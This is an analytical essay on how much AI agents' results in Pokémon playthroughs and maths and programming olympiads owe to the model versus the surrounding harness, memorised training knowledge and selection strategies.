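Even this harness had to differ slightly for each model. Claude read the game data as about seven separate pieces of text. Gemini needed them joined into one string before it would reliably process the screenshot. o3 often overlooked information returned by a tool call, so the experimenter moved it into a follow-up message. These adjustments make the comparison fairer, but what counts as "the same harness" is partly a matter of judgement. A developer who had sent all three models the data in Claude's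 format could have mistaken a formatting problem for a lack of ability.

All three models had trouble finding the stairs in the opening bedroom, typically wandering for 50 to 70 actions, but they otherwise failed in different ways. Gemini's vision was slightly better than Claude's, though Claude was better at recognising its own mistakes. o3 once walked straight to the stairs and chose its first Pokémon about as fast as possible, but it also persisted in errors for hundreds of actions. It once spent 800 actions, at a cost of about $100, on a place it had misidentified as a Pokémon Center, where players heal their teams.

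The experimenter named no clear winner in the shared harness and was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. This evidence is informal and comes from short runs, which cost about $30 per 2,000 steps. Still, the large gap between the two streams nearly disappeared when the models had similar help, which suggests that the harness accounted for much of it.

Larger differences between models do show up in a shared harness. Google ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in Joel Zhang's harness and found that the choice of model had a strong effect. Flash acted faster but needed more actions, and often failed to find even simple routes. Since the route-finder was a copy of Gemini, a weaker model probably also meant a weaker tool. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing the model throughout the system, including in the tools that run on it.

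*Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a race Joel Zhang ran in late 2025 between two generations of Gemini in the same harness. Crystal is a longer game with 16 badges. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory*, Gemini 3 Pro had won all of them and defeated Red, the hidden final opponent, by the time Gemini 2.5 Pro had won four. This was only one race, but a 12-badge lead is hard to attribute to luck. The difference in speed is less certain. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that the newer model was "at least twice" as fast and mentions estimates of eight times, but both figures involve guessing when the older model would have finished.

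### What changed before Claude finished

Claude Opus 4.7 completed Red in May 2026, an event whose date Metaculus forecasters had been trying to predict. Better vision and Hershey's changes to the harness may both have contributed. Vision is the more obvious explanation, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road.

Opus 4.7 had new tools for zooming in on part of the screen and for saving screenshots as a visual memory. It could also enter longer sequences of buttons in a single step, including repeated presses of the A button in menus and dialogue. Running away from the random battles in Victory Road therefore used less of the context window, which left more for the puzzles.

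Hershey had also reduced the harness in other ways, removing the critic, some hints about the visuals and some of the general advice. He had lifted earlier limits on the model's memory files and button presses, which were meant to prevent mistakes. Joel Zhang was also reducing his harness. By about March 2026, Gemini had finished Blue without the text map, the ready-made helpers for routes and boulders, or the labels showing where it could walk, although it could still write its own Python scripts to find routes.

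Of the changes on the Claude side, the zoom tool seems the least likely to have been decisive, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. The saved screenshots helped a little, for instance when Opus 4.7 was looking for a Pokémon Center it had passed. One viewer thought the repeated presses of the A button mattered more than the zoom tool. Opus 4.7 also had some luck, because it had thrown away the item that teaches Dig. Earlier Claude models had used that move to escape from caves when they were confused, which undid their progress.

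Vision may not have been the main obstacle. Viewers of the previous run reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed the switches and once or twice suspected what they were, but then dismissed them as decoration. If so, the improvement was partly in reasoning. Running Opus 4.6 in the new harness would be the most helpful experiment, but there is no public record of anyone doing so. Opus 4.7 probably deserves most of the credit for getting through Victory Road, but that judgement is based on where the earlier models failed, not on a controlled comparison.

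### Hours, steps and button presses

Claude 3.7 had used 215,000 actions without finishing Red, and GPT-5 finished it in 6,470 steps. The two counts have no shared definition, so the 33-fold difference is not a reliable measure of effort. *Gemini 2.5* counts each sequence of button presses the agent sends as one action, however long the sequence, and Google warns that other projects may count differently. Even within the Claude project, a step by Opus 4.7 could contain many more presses than a step by Opus 4.6.

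Google prefers to count hours, which account for some models taking longer over each action. But hours also depend on things unrelated to how well a model plays. Joel Zhang, in a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion of the Crystal race, wrote that Gemini 3 Pro was often overloaded and spent long periods offline, much more so than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bradshaw also found that the clock and action counter on the Gemini stream had not been running for roughly the first 48 hours. All the public streams pause the game while the model thinks, so slow thinking adds hours but never puts the model at a disadvantage within the game.

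Counting button presses, the inputs the game receives, would remove the advantage of long sequences, but it would still measure the model and the harness together. A route-finding tool presses buttons on the model's behalf, and a good map saves presses that a model without one would waste on dead ends.

In-game time is a better common unit. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts the frames displayed before the player wins the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 44 minutes at 60 frames a second. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, while the human record is about 40,435. All three models won the badge, so a test that recorded only success would have missed the threefold difference between the fastest and the slowest. A run in a different harness still could not be compared directly with these, even if it were measured in frames.

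Chance also makes runs hard to compare. Bradshaw observes that Claude took very different amounts of time to get out of Mt. Moon on different attempts, and that Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag was too full for an item it needed. Bradshaw estimates that a rigorous comparison would require at least 10 complete playthroughs, which might take a year, and by then newer models would have replaced the ones being tested.

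One finished game is enough to prove that a particular combination of model and harness can finish, because a player can't become champion by accident. Ranking two models takes much more evidence. If each has only one run, both must play the same game with the same help, and the difference between them must be too large for luck to explain. Of the runs in the table, only the Crystal race comes close to meeting these conditions.

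A long run also provides more information than its final result. A commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) values the game because it consists of many different tasks that people know from childhood, so watching a model play gives useful intuitions about its abilities, though without statistical power. Observations of this kind, such as those about switches and key cards, are often more informative about the model than its badge count, because an observer can see what the harness supplied at that moment and what the model did with it.

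### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues designed the speedrunning track of the PokéAgent Challenge to make such comparisons possible. Every agent plays Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader and passes the same 15 milestones. The game keeps running while the model computes its next action, and agents that complete the route are ranked by their time. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best human speedrunner the organisers recruited took 18 minutes.

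The organisers ran five models in their own harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, with a mean of about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed the route, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, and GPT-5.2 came between Claude and the Gemini models. Because all five models used the same harness, these differences come from the models, at least in this harness.

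The slowest Claude run took more than three times as long as the fastest, although both used the same model and harness and covered only the opening part of a game. This makes it even harder to draw conclusions from the twofold difference between Gemini's two runs of Blue.

The ranking still depends on whether runs are measured in time or actions. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but used more actions, so Flash is better if the world keeps changing while the agent decides, and Pro is better if actions need to be kept to a minimum. The organisers chose real time for the sensible reason that delays matter when agents act in the world, but their ranking therefore combines the quality of a model's decisions with the speed of the servers that run it.

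Karten and colleagues also tried other harnesses, connecting Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line agent, all built mainly for programming, to the game. These agents struggled to stay coherent over thousands of decisions and made false assumptions about their progress, although the organisers report that the same underlying models succeed in the specialised harness.

The coding agents had access to the map, the team, the bag and a route-finding tool, as the organisers' own agent did, so their trouble probably did not come from a lack of information about the game. The specialised harness also had a long-term knowledge base, summaries of progress, helpers for particular tasks and a critic. Karten and colleagues emphasise memory and detailed plans, which fits the mistakes they saw. But the harnesses differ in all these parts at once, so it would take an ablation to establish how much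 each one contributed.

The 2025 contest on this track shows that a leaderboard may reveal little about language models. Of 22 teams with valid entries, six completed the route. The winner, Heatz, took 40 minutes 13 seconds, about half the time of an average human. Heatz used a language model to divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts, improved the networks through trial and error, and used them to play the game. The runner-up trained a network without using a language model. The fastest agent in which a language model made the decisions during play took 1 hour 29 minutes.

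The entry from a team called Deepest is more useful for separating the model from the harness. Deepest came fifth, in 2 hours 4 minutes, and used only 649 actions against the winner's 1,608. Its model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a generation older than Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged 20 minutes more in the organisers' harness. The 20-minute gap means little, because a single contest entry is not strictly comparable with an average over several runs, but it is striking that the older model kept up at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash had often failed to find simple routes through Pokémon Blue when it had to reason them out. Deepest gave it a guidebook, pictures of the buildings it had to find and a search algorithm that computed routes across the tiles it had seen, so the model no longer had to work out routes itself.

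## Pokémon runs from screenshots alone

In 2026, two companies reported Pokémon wins without most of this help. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and wrote that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed, the remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". In a vision-only run, the model plays from screenshots and gets no data from the game's memory. The company added in a video caption that Fable 5 had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. A month earlier, Opus 4.7 had finished Red with a more extensive harness.

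The launch page gives outsiders little to check. It contains no code, step count, cost or number of attempts, and Anthropic's time-lapse video shortens the whole game to 52 seconds. The page also doesn't explain what "minimal" means. The harness must have included some form of memory, because a full playthrough doesn't fit in a context window.

On 29 July, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness, on a stream called GPT_Plays_Pokemon. OpenAI gave no step count or cost, so nobody can use the two wins to rank the models. But the second win makes it less likely that Fable 5's win was a fluke or depended on something specific to Anthropic's setup.

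### Hu's replication

In July 2026 Qingze Hu, a programmer and Pokémon fan, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page* also reviews nine open-source Pokémon harnesses. Some were described as showing the model only the screen but gave it coordinates from the game's memory. Only one used screenshots alone, and its runs ended after 100 turns because it had no memory.

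Hu's own harness is about 800 lines of code. Each turn, the model receives one enlarged screenshot and the text of its own notes. It has two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for overwriting the notes. Every 20 turns, the harness prompts the model for a summary, which replaces the whole history, including the images. The harness has no map, route-finder or critic. Hu inferred this design from Anthropic's caption, the simplified harness that Hershey had released and the company's writing about memory, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how closely it matches the original.

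Fable 5 played a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, with a cap of 2,000 turns. A turn is one screenshot and one decision, which can include several button presses. The model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. By the cap, the run had taken 6 hours 45 minutes and cost $73.50, and the model was on Route 3, heading for Mt. Moon.

In the logs, Fable 5 does some of the work that more elaborate harnesses had done for earlier models. On Route 1 it bumped into a ledge, searched along it for a gap and wrote in its notes that the player can cross ledges only downward. According to Hu, that note was still there after dozens of summaries, and the model never had trouble with a ledge again.

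The replication confirms that Fable 5 can play FireRed from screenshots in a thin harness at least as far as the first badge, but not that it can finish the game. Hu writes that at this pace finishing is a matter of budget, not capability, but one badge out of eight is too little evidence for that. The run had not yet reached Mt. Moon or Victory Road, where earlier Claude models had stalled, and it is not clear that a larger budget would get a model past them.

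The budget is hard to estimate. Hu reports that the 2,000 turns advanced the in-game clock by about 19 minutes, compares this with 25 hours for a human playthrough, and predicts tens of thousands of turns, but those times imply nearly 160,000 turns and about $5,800. In a later post, Hu equates the same stretch of the game with 2.5 to 3 hours of human play, which implies roughly 20,000 turns or fewer and about $700.

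The in-game clock moved 19 minutes in a session of almost seven hours, and Hu's prompt told the model that the game advances only when it acts. Both are hard to reconcile with Hu's description of the game as running in real time while the model thinks, which Hu counts as one way the replication was harder than it needed to be.

### The help that remained

Even this harness drew on lessons from earlier runs. Hu says that every rule in the prompt, which is about 350 words long, came from an earlier failure. Hu added a rule to treat notes as guesses after a small model wrote that no direction worked and then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns. Hu also added a warning that introductory scenes repeat until the player presses a button. The software waits for the picture to settle before taking a screenshot, and prompts the model again when a reply contains no tool call.

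None of this shows the model where to go. But Hu had watched models fail and then changed the setup to prevent the same failures, which is a milder version of what Joel Zhang did for Gemini.

Hu later noticed that the original prompt had also helped the model by telling it to record its location, objective, team and main lessons in its notes. Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* describes this checklist as scaffolding hidden in the prompt's wording. The new version lets the model decide what to write, limits the notes to about 1,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) and warns that anything left out of a rewrite is lost.

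Hu tried both versions on FireRed with Kimi K3. Under the old rule, K3 rewrote its notes 160 times. In one rewrite, it dropped that it had already delivered a parcel, so it went back to repeat the errand and lost roughly 470 turns. Under the new rule, it made 69 rewrites, each about three times as long, and marked finished tasks as finished. It also recorded that some roadside trees were steps it could climb, and it kept treating them as steps despite what was on the screen.

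Each rule was tested in only one run, and the runs had different starting Pokémon, so the comparison can't establish how much the wording changed K3's play. But K3 wasted almost a quarter of its run because of the lost note, and most descriptions of a "minimal" setup would leave out how the harness stores notes.

How much a harness helps can also depend on the model using it, even when the harness is as thin as a notebook. Anthropic reports that in the card game Slay the Spire, access to memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

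### Oak's Parcel

Early in FireRed, a shop clerk in Viridian City gives the player a parcel for Professor Oak, who hands over the Pokédex, an electronic encyclopaedia, in return. Long before this errand came up, Fable 5 wrote a plan in its notes to go to Viridian City, get "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and take it back to Oak. It wrote this at turn 78, while still in Oak's laboratory, and the clerk handed over the parcel at turn 219. Before its rival had chosen a Pokémon, the model also wrote that the rival would choose Charmander.

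Hu's turn numbers are not entirely consistent. One passage has the model fighting a trainer on Route 3 at turn 1,725, but Hu dates the first gym badge to turn 1,785, and the player reaches Route 3 after that gym. The order of events in the parcel episode is clear anyway, because the same note lists leaving the laboratory as something still to do.

The parcel is much better evidence of memorised knowledge than Hu's other examples. The game was in Chinese and Fable 5 used English place names throughout, but it could have translated them. It also recognised the Route 3 trainer from a famous remark about shorts, but that remark may well have been on the screen. The parcel's name could not have come from the screen, whether or not the model's account of its own reasoning is accurate.

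The model's knowledge of Pokémon likely comes from the enormous amount of writing about the game on the internet, which includes walkthroughs for nearly every step. Removing a harness changes what the software puts into the model's input, but at every turn the model can still draw on what it learned from those walkthroughs in training.

A prompt also cannot reliably stop a model from using what it already knows about Pokémon. Hu told Fable 5 in capital letters not to rely on what it remembered about the game. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a description of Anthropic's earlier stream, reports that the stream used a similar reminder. Hu argues that no model could obey such a rule strictly, since even recognising a health bar requires prior knowledge. Fable 5 still planned from memory, but checked the plan against the screen.

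The harness contained no guide to the game, but Fable 5 had evidently learned much of what a guide contains. Anthropic never claimed that the model hadn't read about the game, though readers can easily get that impression. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that Fable 5 had no access to "maps, guides, or game-state information", where Anthropic had written "navigation aids".

People judge the same information differently depending on where it is stored. Joel Zhang thought it would be unfair to give Gemini a real walkthrough. In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen admits that another AI player "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". Fable 5 also knew where to go next, but it had learned this from its training data, so its run still counted as vision-only.

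However, remembering the story helps less than having a walkthrough open. After beating the trainers in Viridian Forest, Fable 5 took about another 700 turns to reach the next city. A model can also remember details from the wrong version of the game. Gemini believed that the guard in Blue wanted tea, which would have been correct in FireRed.

### Runs in other games

If memorised walkthroughs help a great deal, the same model should do worse in games it knows less well. Hu ran several tests that bear on this, all with one version or another of the vision-only harness:

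| Model | Game | Turns | Cost | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | FireRed | 2,000 | $73.50 | first badge, then Route 3 |
| Kimi K3, old notes rule | FireRed | 1,999 | $16.60 | partway through Viridian Forest |
| Fable 5 | Crystal | 763, with restarts | not given | Route 29, near the start |
| Fable 5 | Sapphire | 2,000 | $93.87 | first badge, then the second gym |
| Fable 5 | Team Rocket Edition | 2,000 | $113.44 | middle of the first mission |

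The comparison with K3 uses the same game and harness. In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, Hu describes K3's memory of the game as an outline and Fable 5's as a script. Both memories included the parcel, for instance, but K3's didn't include whether the laboratory was to the north or the south. By turn 700, Fable 5 had got about as far as K3 did in its whole run. Memory may explain part of that gap, but so may the 470-turn detour and other differences between the models.

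In Crystal, Fable 5 started from the beginning three times and never got across Route 29. Hu attributes this to a vaguer memory of Crystal's Johto region. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because fans have documented Crystal thoroughly too. Crystal is also older and has a lower screen resolution, which could make it harder to play from screenshots.

The Sapphire run, on 7 August, went better than the FireRed one. Fable 5 won its first badge at about turn 1,110, by which point the run had cost $50.23. It also remembered this game in detail. Before entering a wood at turn 539, it predicted both a fight with a criminal team member and a scene with a researcher. Yet throughout its notes, it misidentified the game as Ruby, the companion version.

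Hu, in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, credits the faster progress mainly to two changes in the harness's wording: the new notes rule and the removal of advice to press only one to five buttons at a time. The model then averaged 4.26 presses per turn, up from 3.34. Longer sequences probably saved turns, but the first badge came only 675 turns sooner than in FireRed, and the slow stretch through Viridian Forest could account for all of that difference.

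The most direct test used Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made modification of FireRed with a new story in which the player works for the criminal gang. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu says the game was released in January 2026 and considers it essentially absent from Fable 5's training data. After 2,000 turns and 8 hours 43 minutes, the model was still in the first mission. Hu estimates that a human would get that far in 40 to 60 minutes, about a third of the time a human would need to match Fable 5's progress in FireRed.

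Fable 5 had to work harder for this progress than it did in FireRed. It used the word "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264, and wrote 80% more text per turn. Its working habits hardly changed, as it updated its notes 66 times, compared with 68, and the share of repeated screens rose only from 8% to 11%. It beat a rival recruit in a rematch after writing a plan and training for it.

The model couldn't keep track of places. At turn 456 it stood in front of what looked like a Pokémon Center and walked on. At turn 1,570 it noted that a quest led to a chef in the island's Pokémon Center, then returned to the gang's base. Near the end of the run it was still guessing where the building was. This supports Joel Zhang's argument on *Gemini Plays Pokemon* for giving models a map. The run also suggests that in FireRed a remembered walkthrough can partly make up for not having one.

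Hu treats the threefold difference as a rough estimate of how much the memorised walkthroughs helped, while acknowledging that the games differ too. The opening maze in Team Rocket Edition is much harder than FireRed's first town. Hu had also rewritten the notes rule since the FireRed run and doesn't specify which version this run used. Fable 5 still had knowledge of how Pokémon games work, and it recalled from the original FireRed that the gang's warehouse has doors with passwords. Lacking a memorised walkthrough probably slowed the model down, but a single run in a different game can't establish by how much.

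Hu has proposed a better experiment, in which the model plays FireRed with its map secretly rearranged. The game would look the same and follow the same rules, but remembered routes would be wrong. Hu has not yet posted a result. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a benchmark of 24 Game Boy titles, similarly includes obscure fan-made games because models have seen less of them in training. Its execution test has 500 short tasks across ten games, which models play using only screen images and buttons.

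OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. This is some evidence that the model can win without having seen a walkthrough, because nobody could have written one for that challenge in time for its training. However, the model was running in Codex, a much more elaborate harness than Hu's, and it may have known the first Slay the Spire well.

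### Whether remembered knowledge counts as help

Vision-only runs are appealing because a model seems to deserve more credit when its harness does less. This is correct for help during play. No software identified walkable tiles or computed routes for Fable 5, so the model had to do both itself.

Someone could extend the same reasoning to the walkthroughs. Whatever a model learned in training is part of the model and carries over to any harness. People don't give a doctor less credit for a diagnosis remembered from a textbook. Earlier Claude models had presumably learned from Pokémon guides too, yet they struggled with FireRed even with extra tools. Fable 5 must therefore have improved at seeing, planning, or at least recalling and using what it had read.

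Hu replies that a closed-book exam is valid even if a student has memorised the textbook, but the score then means something different. This is a good answer and is compatible with the defence of the model. Fable 5's memory deserves full credit if the claim is that it can finish FireRed with very little added software, because memory is part of that ability. But if the claim is that it can find its way through an unfamiliar world by sight, its memory is outside help, like Gemini's map, because it supplies some of what the test is meant to measure.

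Deliberate training on the game would make credit even harder to assign. Hu wonders whether Anthropic gave its models extra Pokémon material, since the company has long used the game as a showcase. Hu has no evidence of this, and public walkthroughs are enough to explain the models' knowledge of the game. But if a developer did prepare a model for a particular game, part of the result would come from engineering done during training, which outsiders could not find by reading the harness code. Hu suggests giving several companies' models a quiz on obscure details of FireRed. It would be suspicious if one model scored unusually high compared with others of similar size. Size matters because larger models tend to remember more.

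## Contest entries that used code, search or hand-built strategies

An olympiad entry is easier to judge than a Pokémon run in some ways. The problems are new, so a model can't have learned from a walkthrough, and every entry gets marks on the same scale. Several teams have also published one model's scores with and without the parts they added.

### Perfect scores at the 2026 mathematics olympiad

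The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days, each worth seven marks for a complete proof. In 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42. In July 2026, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), scored the full 42.

Both entries were systems built around a model. According to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), Huawei's Celia was an agent designed for the contest, not a general-purpose model. It translated each problem into a formal representation, verified its intermediate results, and called tools for symbolic algebra and drawing figures. RedNote used a branch of its dots3-note model inside a harness that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them.

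Most of the credit went to the model, as in Chen (2026), *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (Van Weelie, 2026) rightly attributes the 42 marks to the branch in its harness, not to the version of the model that RedNote released in August. The contest rules don't settle whether the model or the engineered system deserves the credit. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* quotes RedNote as saying that the rules prohibited any human intervention during the test. That excludes hints like those Joel Zhang gave Gemini, but allows any amount of engineering beforehand.

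Claude Opus 5 also scored 42 on the same problems in Anthropic's own test, with no agent harness and no tools. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model wrote four independent proofs for each problem, with a limit of 256,000 tokens per proof. A panel of three models accepted all 24, and human experts gave full marks to the six they graded. Even this setup had a minor retry rule. If an attempt used up the limit, Anthropic ran it again with the model set to think less, and one solution needed such a retry.

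A sufficiently strong model didn't need a custom harness to get full marks in 2026. The harnesses may still have helped Huawei and RedNote, whose models may well be weaker than Opus 5. Running the same models on the same problems without the harnesses would test this. Full marks also make systems hard to compare, because a system that barely solved the last problem gets the same 42 as one that could have solved much harder ones.

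Gold required only 29 marks, and fairly simple setups could reach that too. In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, describes a harness whose only tool submitted the solution. Cline warns that with so few problems, small changes such as a different prompt or a retry can alter the result.

### Choosing which programs to submit

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants write programs that must pass hidden tests. Each problem is divided into subtasks worth separate points. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keeps the best result on each subtask. An AI system can write thousands of programs in the time available, so it needs a way to pick out good ones to submit.

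OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 contest and described it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Its model was o1, the company's first reasoning model, with extra training on hard programming problems. Around this model, engineers built a strategy for choosing submissions:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
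2. The model also wrote code to generate random test inputs and to check that the inputs were valid. The system ran the programs on 256 of these inputs and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster.
3. A learned scoring function rated the programs. The system subtracted points for failed tests, and for each earlier submission from the same cluster. OpenAI tuned the size of these penalties on problems from past olympiads.
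4. The system submitted the top program from the top cluster, beginning with the hardest subtask and then taking the others in turn. Once it had solved a subtask, it used the outputs of the successful program to eliminate candidates for larger subtasks that included it.

OpenAI later tried its next model, o3, on the same problems with a much simpler rule. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

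| System | Submissions per problem | Method of choosing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | random | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | 50 | hand-written strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | none | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | the 50 attempts with the most computation, out of 1,024 | 395.64 |

The hand-written strategy scored 57 points more than random choice would have. But o1-ioi had written programs worth 362 points, 206 more than random choice would have scored, so the strategy recovered only a little over a quarter of the difference. The system failed to find the correct programs that would have earned the other 149 points.

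The score of 362 reflects help from the contest's hidden tests as well as the model's ability, because the system could submit 10,000 programs and the tests determined which ones worked. OpenAI fairly calls the result a demonstration of the model's potential, but a programmer who has to deliver one working program usually has no hidden tests to check it against.

OpenAI concludes from o3's score that large-scale training can replace strategies written by hand. The result supports this for the strategy used in 2024. However, o3 still had 1,024 attempts at each problem, a rule for choosing among them and the ability to run code. There is also no score for o3 with the 2024 strategy, which might have raised its score too.

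Part of the strategy had, in effect, moved into the model. When o3 couldn't easily verify an answer, it often wrote a second, simpler but slower program and compared its outputs with those of the fast one. OpenAI reports that o3 learned to do this in training, without anyone designing it. Because the check isn't in o3's harness, an engineer reading the harness might wrongly conclude that the system didn't use one.

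OpenAI also rated the systems on simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The extra training raised the rating from 1,673 to 1,807. Rejecting every program that failed the example tests printed with the problem raised it to 2,092, and the rest of the old strategy raised it to 2,214. That rejection rule, the most obvious part of the strategy, accounted for 285 of the 407 points the strategy added, at least in the order OpenAI introduced the parts. The rating with o3 was 2,724.

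Hand-built selection remained useful after o3 appeared. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) clustered and ranked solutions from gpt-oss-120b, then submitted them in rotation, reaching a gold-level score on the 2025 IOI problems. They describe this as the first such result for a model that anyone can download.

### Alternating between solving and checking

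Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a harness with web search and code disabled, so it could only call the same model again with different instructions.

The model writes a proof, then reviews and improves it. Next it grades the proof and lists any errors and gaps. An optional step removes mistaken complaints from this list. The model then repairs the proof and grades it again. The harness accepts a proof only if it passes grading five times, and rejects it if serious errors persist.

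With this pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. Huang and Yang compare this with a simpler procedure from the evaluation project introduced in *MathArena* (2025). In that procedure, each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and picked the most promising one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang give their own score as about 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%.

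The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of checking. Huang and Yang ran their pipeline "some number of times" to get a correct proof. MathArena's 31.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of marks out of 42, so it is probably an average over several answers. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* looks at the best of four answers instead and finds that Gemini did reasonably well.

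MathArena later provided better evidence by running Huang and Yang's published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% in the pipeline and 57.7% by itself, which would have ranked 3rd and 92nd among the 434 human participants. Because the pipeline was designed for a different contest and released before this one took place, the gain is hard to attribute to tuning on these problems.

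Huang and Yang describe the pipeline as converting the models' latent abilities into rigorous proofs. I expect most readers of the two prompts would agree, because the prompts contain instructions to be rigorous and guidance on classifying errors, but no method for solving any particular problem.

The extra reasoning tokens also helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and nearly always used them all on its first attempt, so each further step gave it up to 32,768 more. A year later, Opus 5's limit per call was almost eight times as high. Part of the 2025 harness therefore worked around a restriction that newer models no longer have.

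Repeated checking couldn't produce an idea the models lacked. All three models failed on Problem 6, which concerns covering a grid with tiles. Gemini's attempted proof depended on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely on one side of the uncovered squares.

The pipeline also hid the differences between the models, because all three solved the same five problems with it. OpenAI's 2025 entry also scored 35 marks, and *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the company's Alexander Wei as saying the entry used no tools or internet. Six problems are too few to distinguish these systems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, warns that such small proof contests can track the field's progress but can't reliably rank models.

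The first two versions of Huang and Yang's paper covered only Gemini. In these versions, Huang and Yang gave the model hints to use mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2, but no hints for Problems 3, 4 and 5. In the third version, they deleted the hints, changed nothing else and still obtained both proofs, though with more computation. The fourth version added Grok-4 and GPT-5, also without hints.

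This shows that Gemini could solve both problems without the hints, and Huang and Yang take it as confirmation that the hints only made the search more efficient. But choosing a method is a large part of solving an olympiad problem, and with a fixed number of attempts, a more efficient search can determine whether the model solves a problem.

Teams have since used the same approach on a larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a version that starts with 128 attempts at each problem, and reports scores of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 41 out of 42 (97.6%) on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. MathArena reports 98% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Extensive searching and checking thus brought an open model level with one of the strongest commercial models on that contest.

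### Geometry with and without a language model

Geometry systems from a few years ago divided the work much more clearly. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, combined a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry. The engine does all the deduction, deriving every fact it can from the problem until the rules produce nothing new. If it hasn't reached the conclusion, the language model suggests an addition to the figure, such as an extra point, and the engine runs again.

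AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, close to the gold medallists' average of 25.9. The same engine solved only 15 when GPT-4, rather than the specially trained model, suggested the constructions.

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, tested how many geometry problems they could solve without a learned model. They used Wu's method, a procedure from the 1970s that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. AlphaGeometry's developers had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, even though their software couldn't express four of the problems. They solved 21 by running it alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem. The title's comparison with silver medallists is slightly generous, since silver medallists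 averaged 22.9 and bronze medallists 19.3.

Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two together solved 27. The language model's contribution therefore depends on what it is compared with, as it does under Northcott's definition. The model added ten problems compared with GPT-4 in the same role, but only six compared with the engine and Wu's method combined. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) used heuristics to choose the constructions, instead of a language model as in AlphaGeometry.

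The selection of the 30 problems also favoured AlphaGeometry, because people had adapted them to a specialised formal language. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and that its successor solved 84%.

### Code and web search in exams

Whether a tool replaces the skill being tested depends on the question as much as the tool. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) requires only a numerical answer. If the problem is to find how many arrangements satisfy a condition, a short program can sometimes count them all, and the model never needs the insight the problem was meant to test. At the IMO, the same program might suggest the answer, but the model would still have to prove it.

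Numerical answers also make it easier to combine attempts. *Solving International Mathematical Olympiad with GPT-OSS-120B (AIMO3)*, by cyberzzhhss, describes a contest entry that ran nine attempts at a time and let each execute Python. If the attempts didn't agree well enough, the harness ran more, and it chose the final answer partly by vote. Voting works because correct attempts end in the same number, whereas two correct proofs can differ in almost every sentence.

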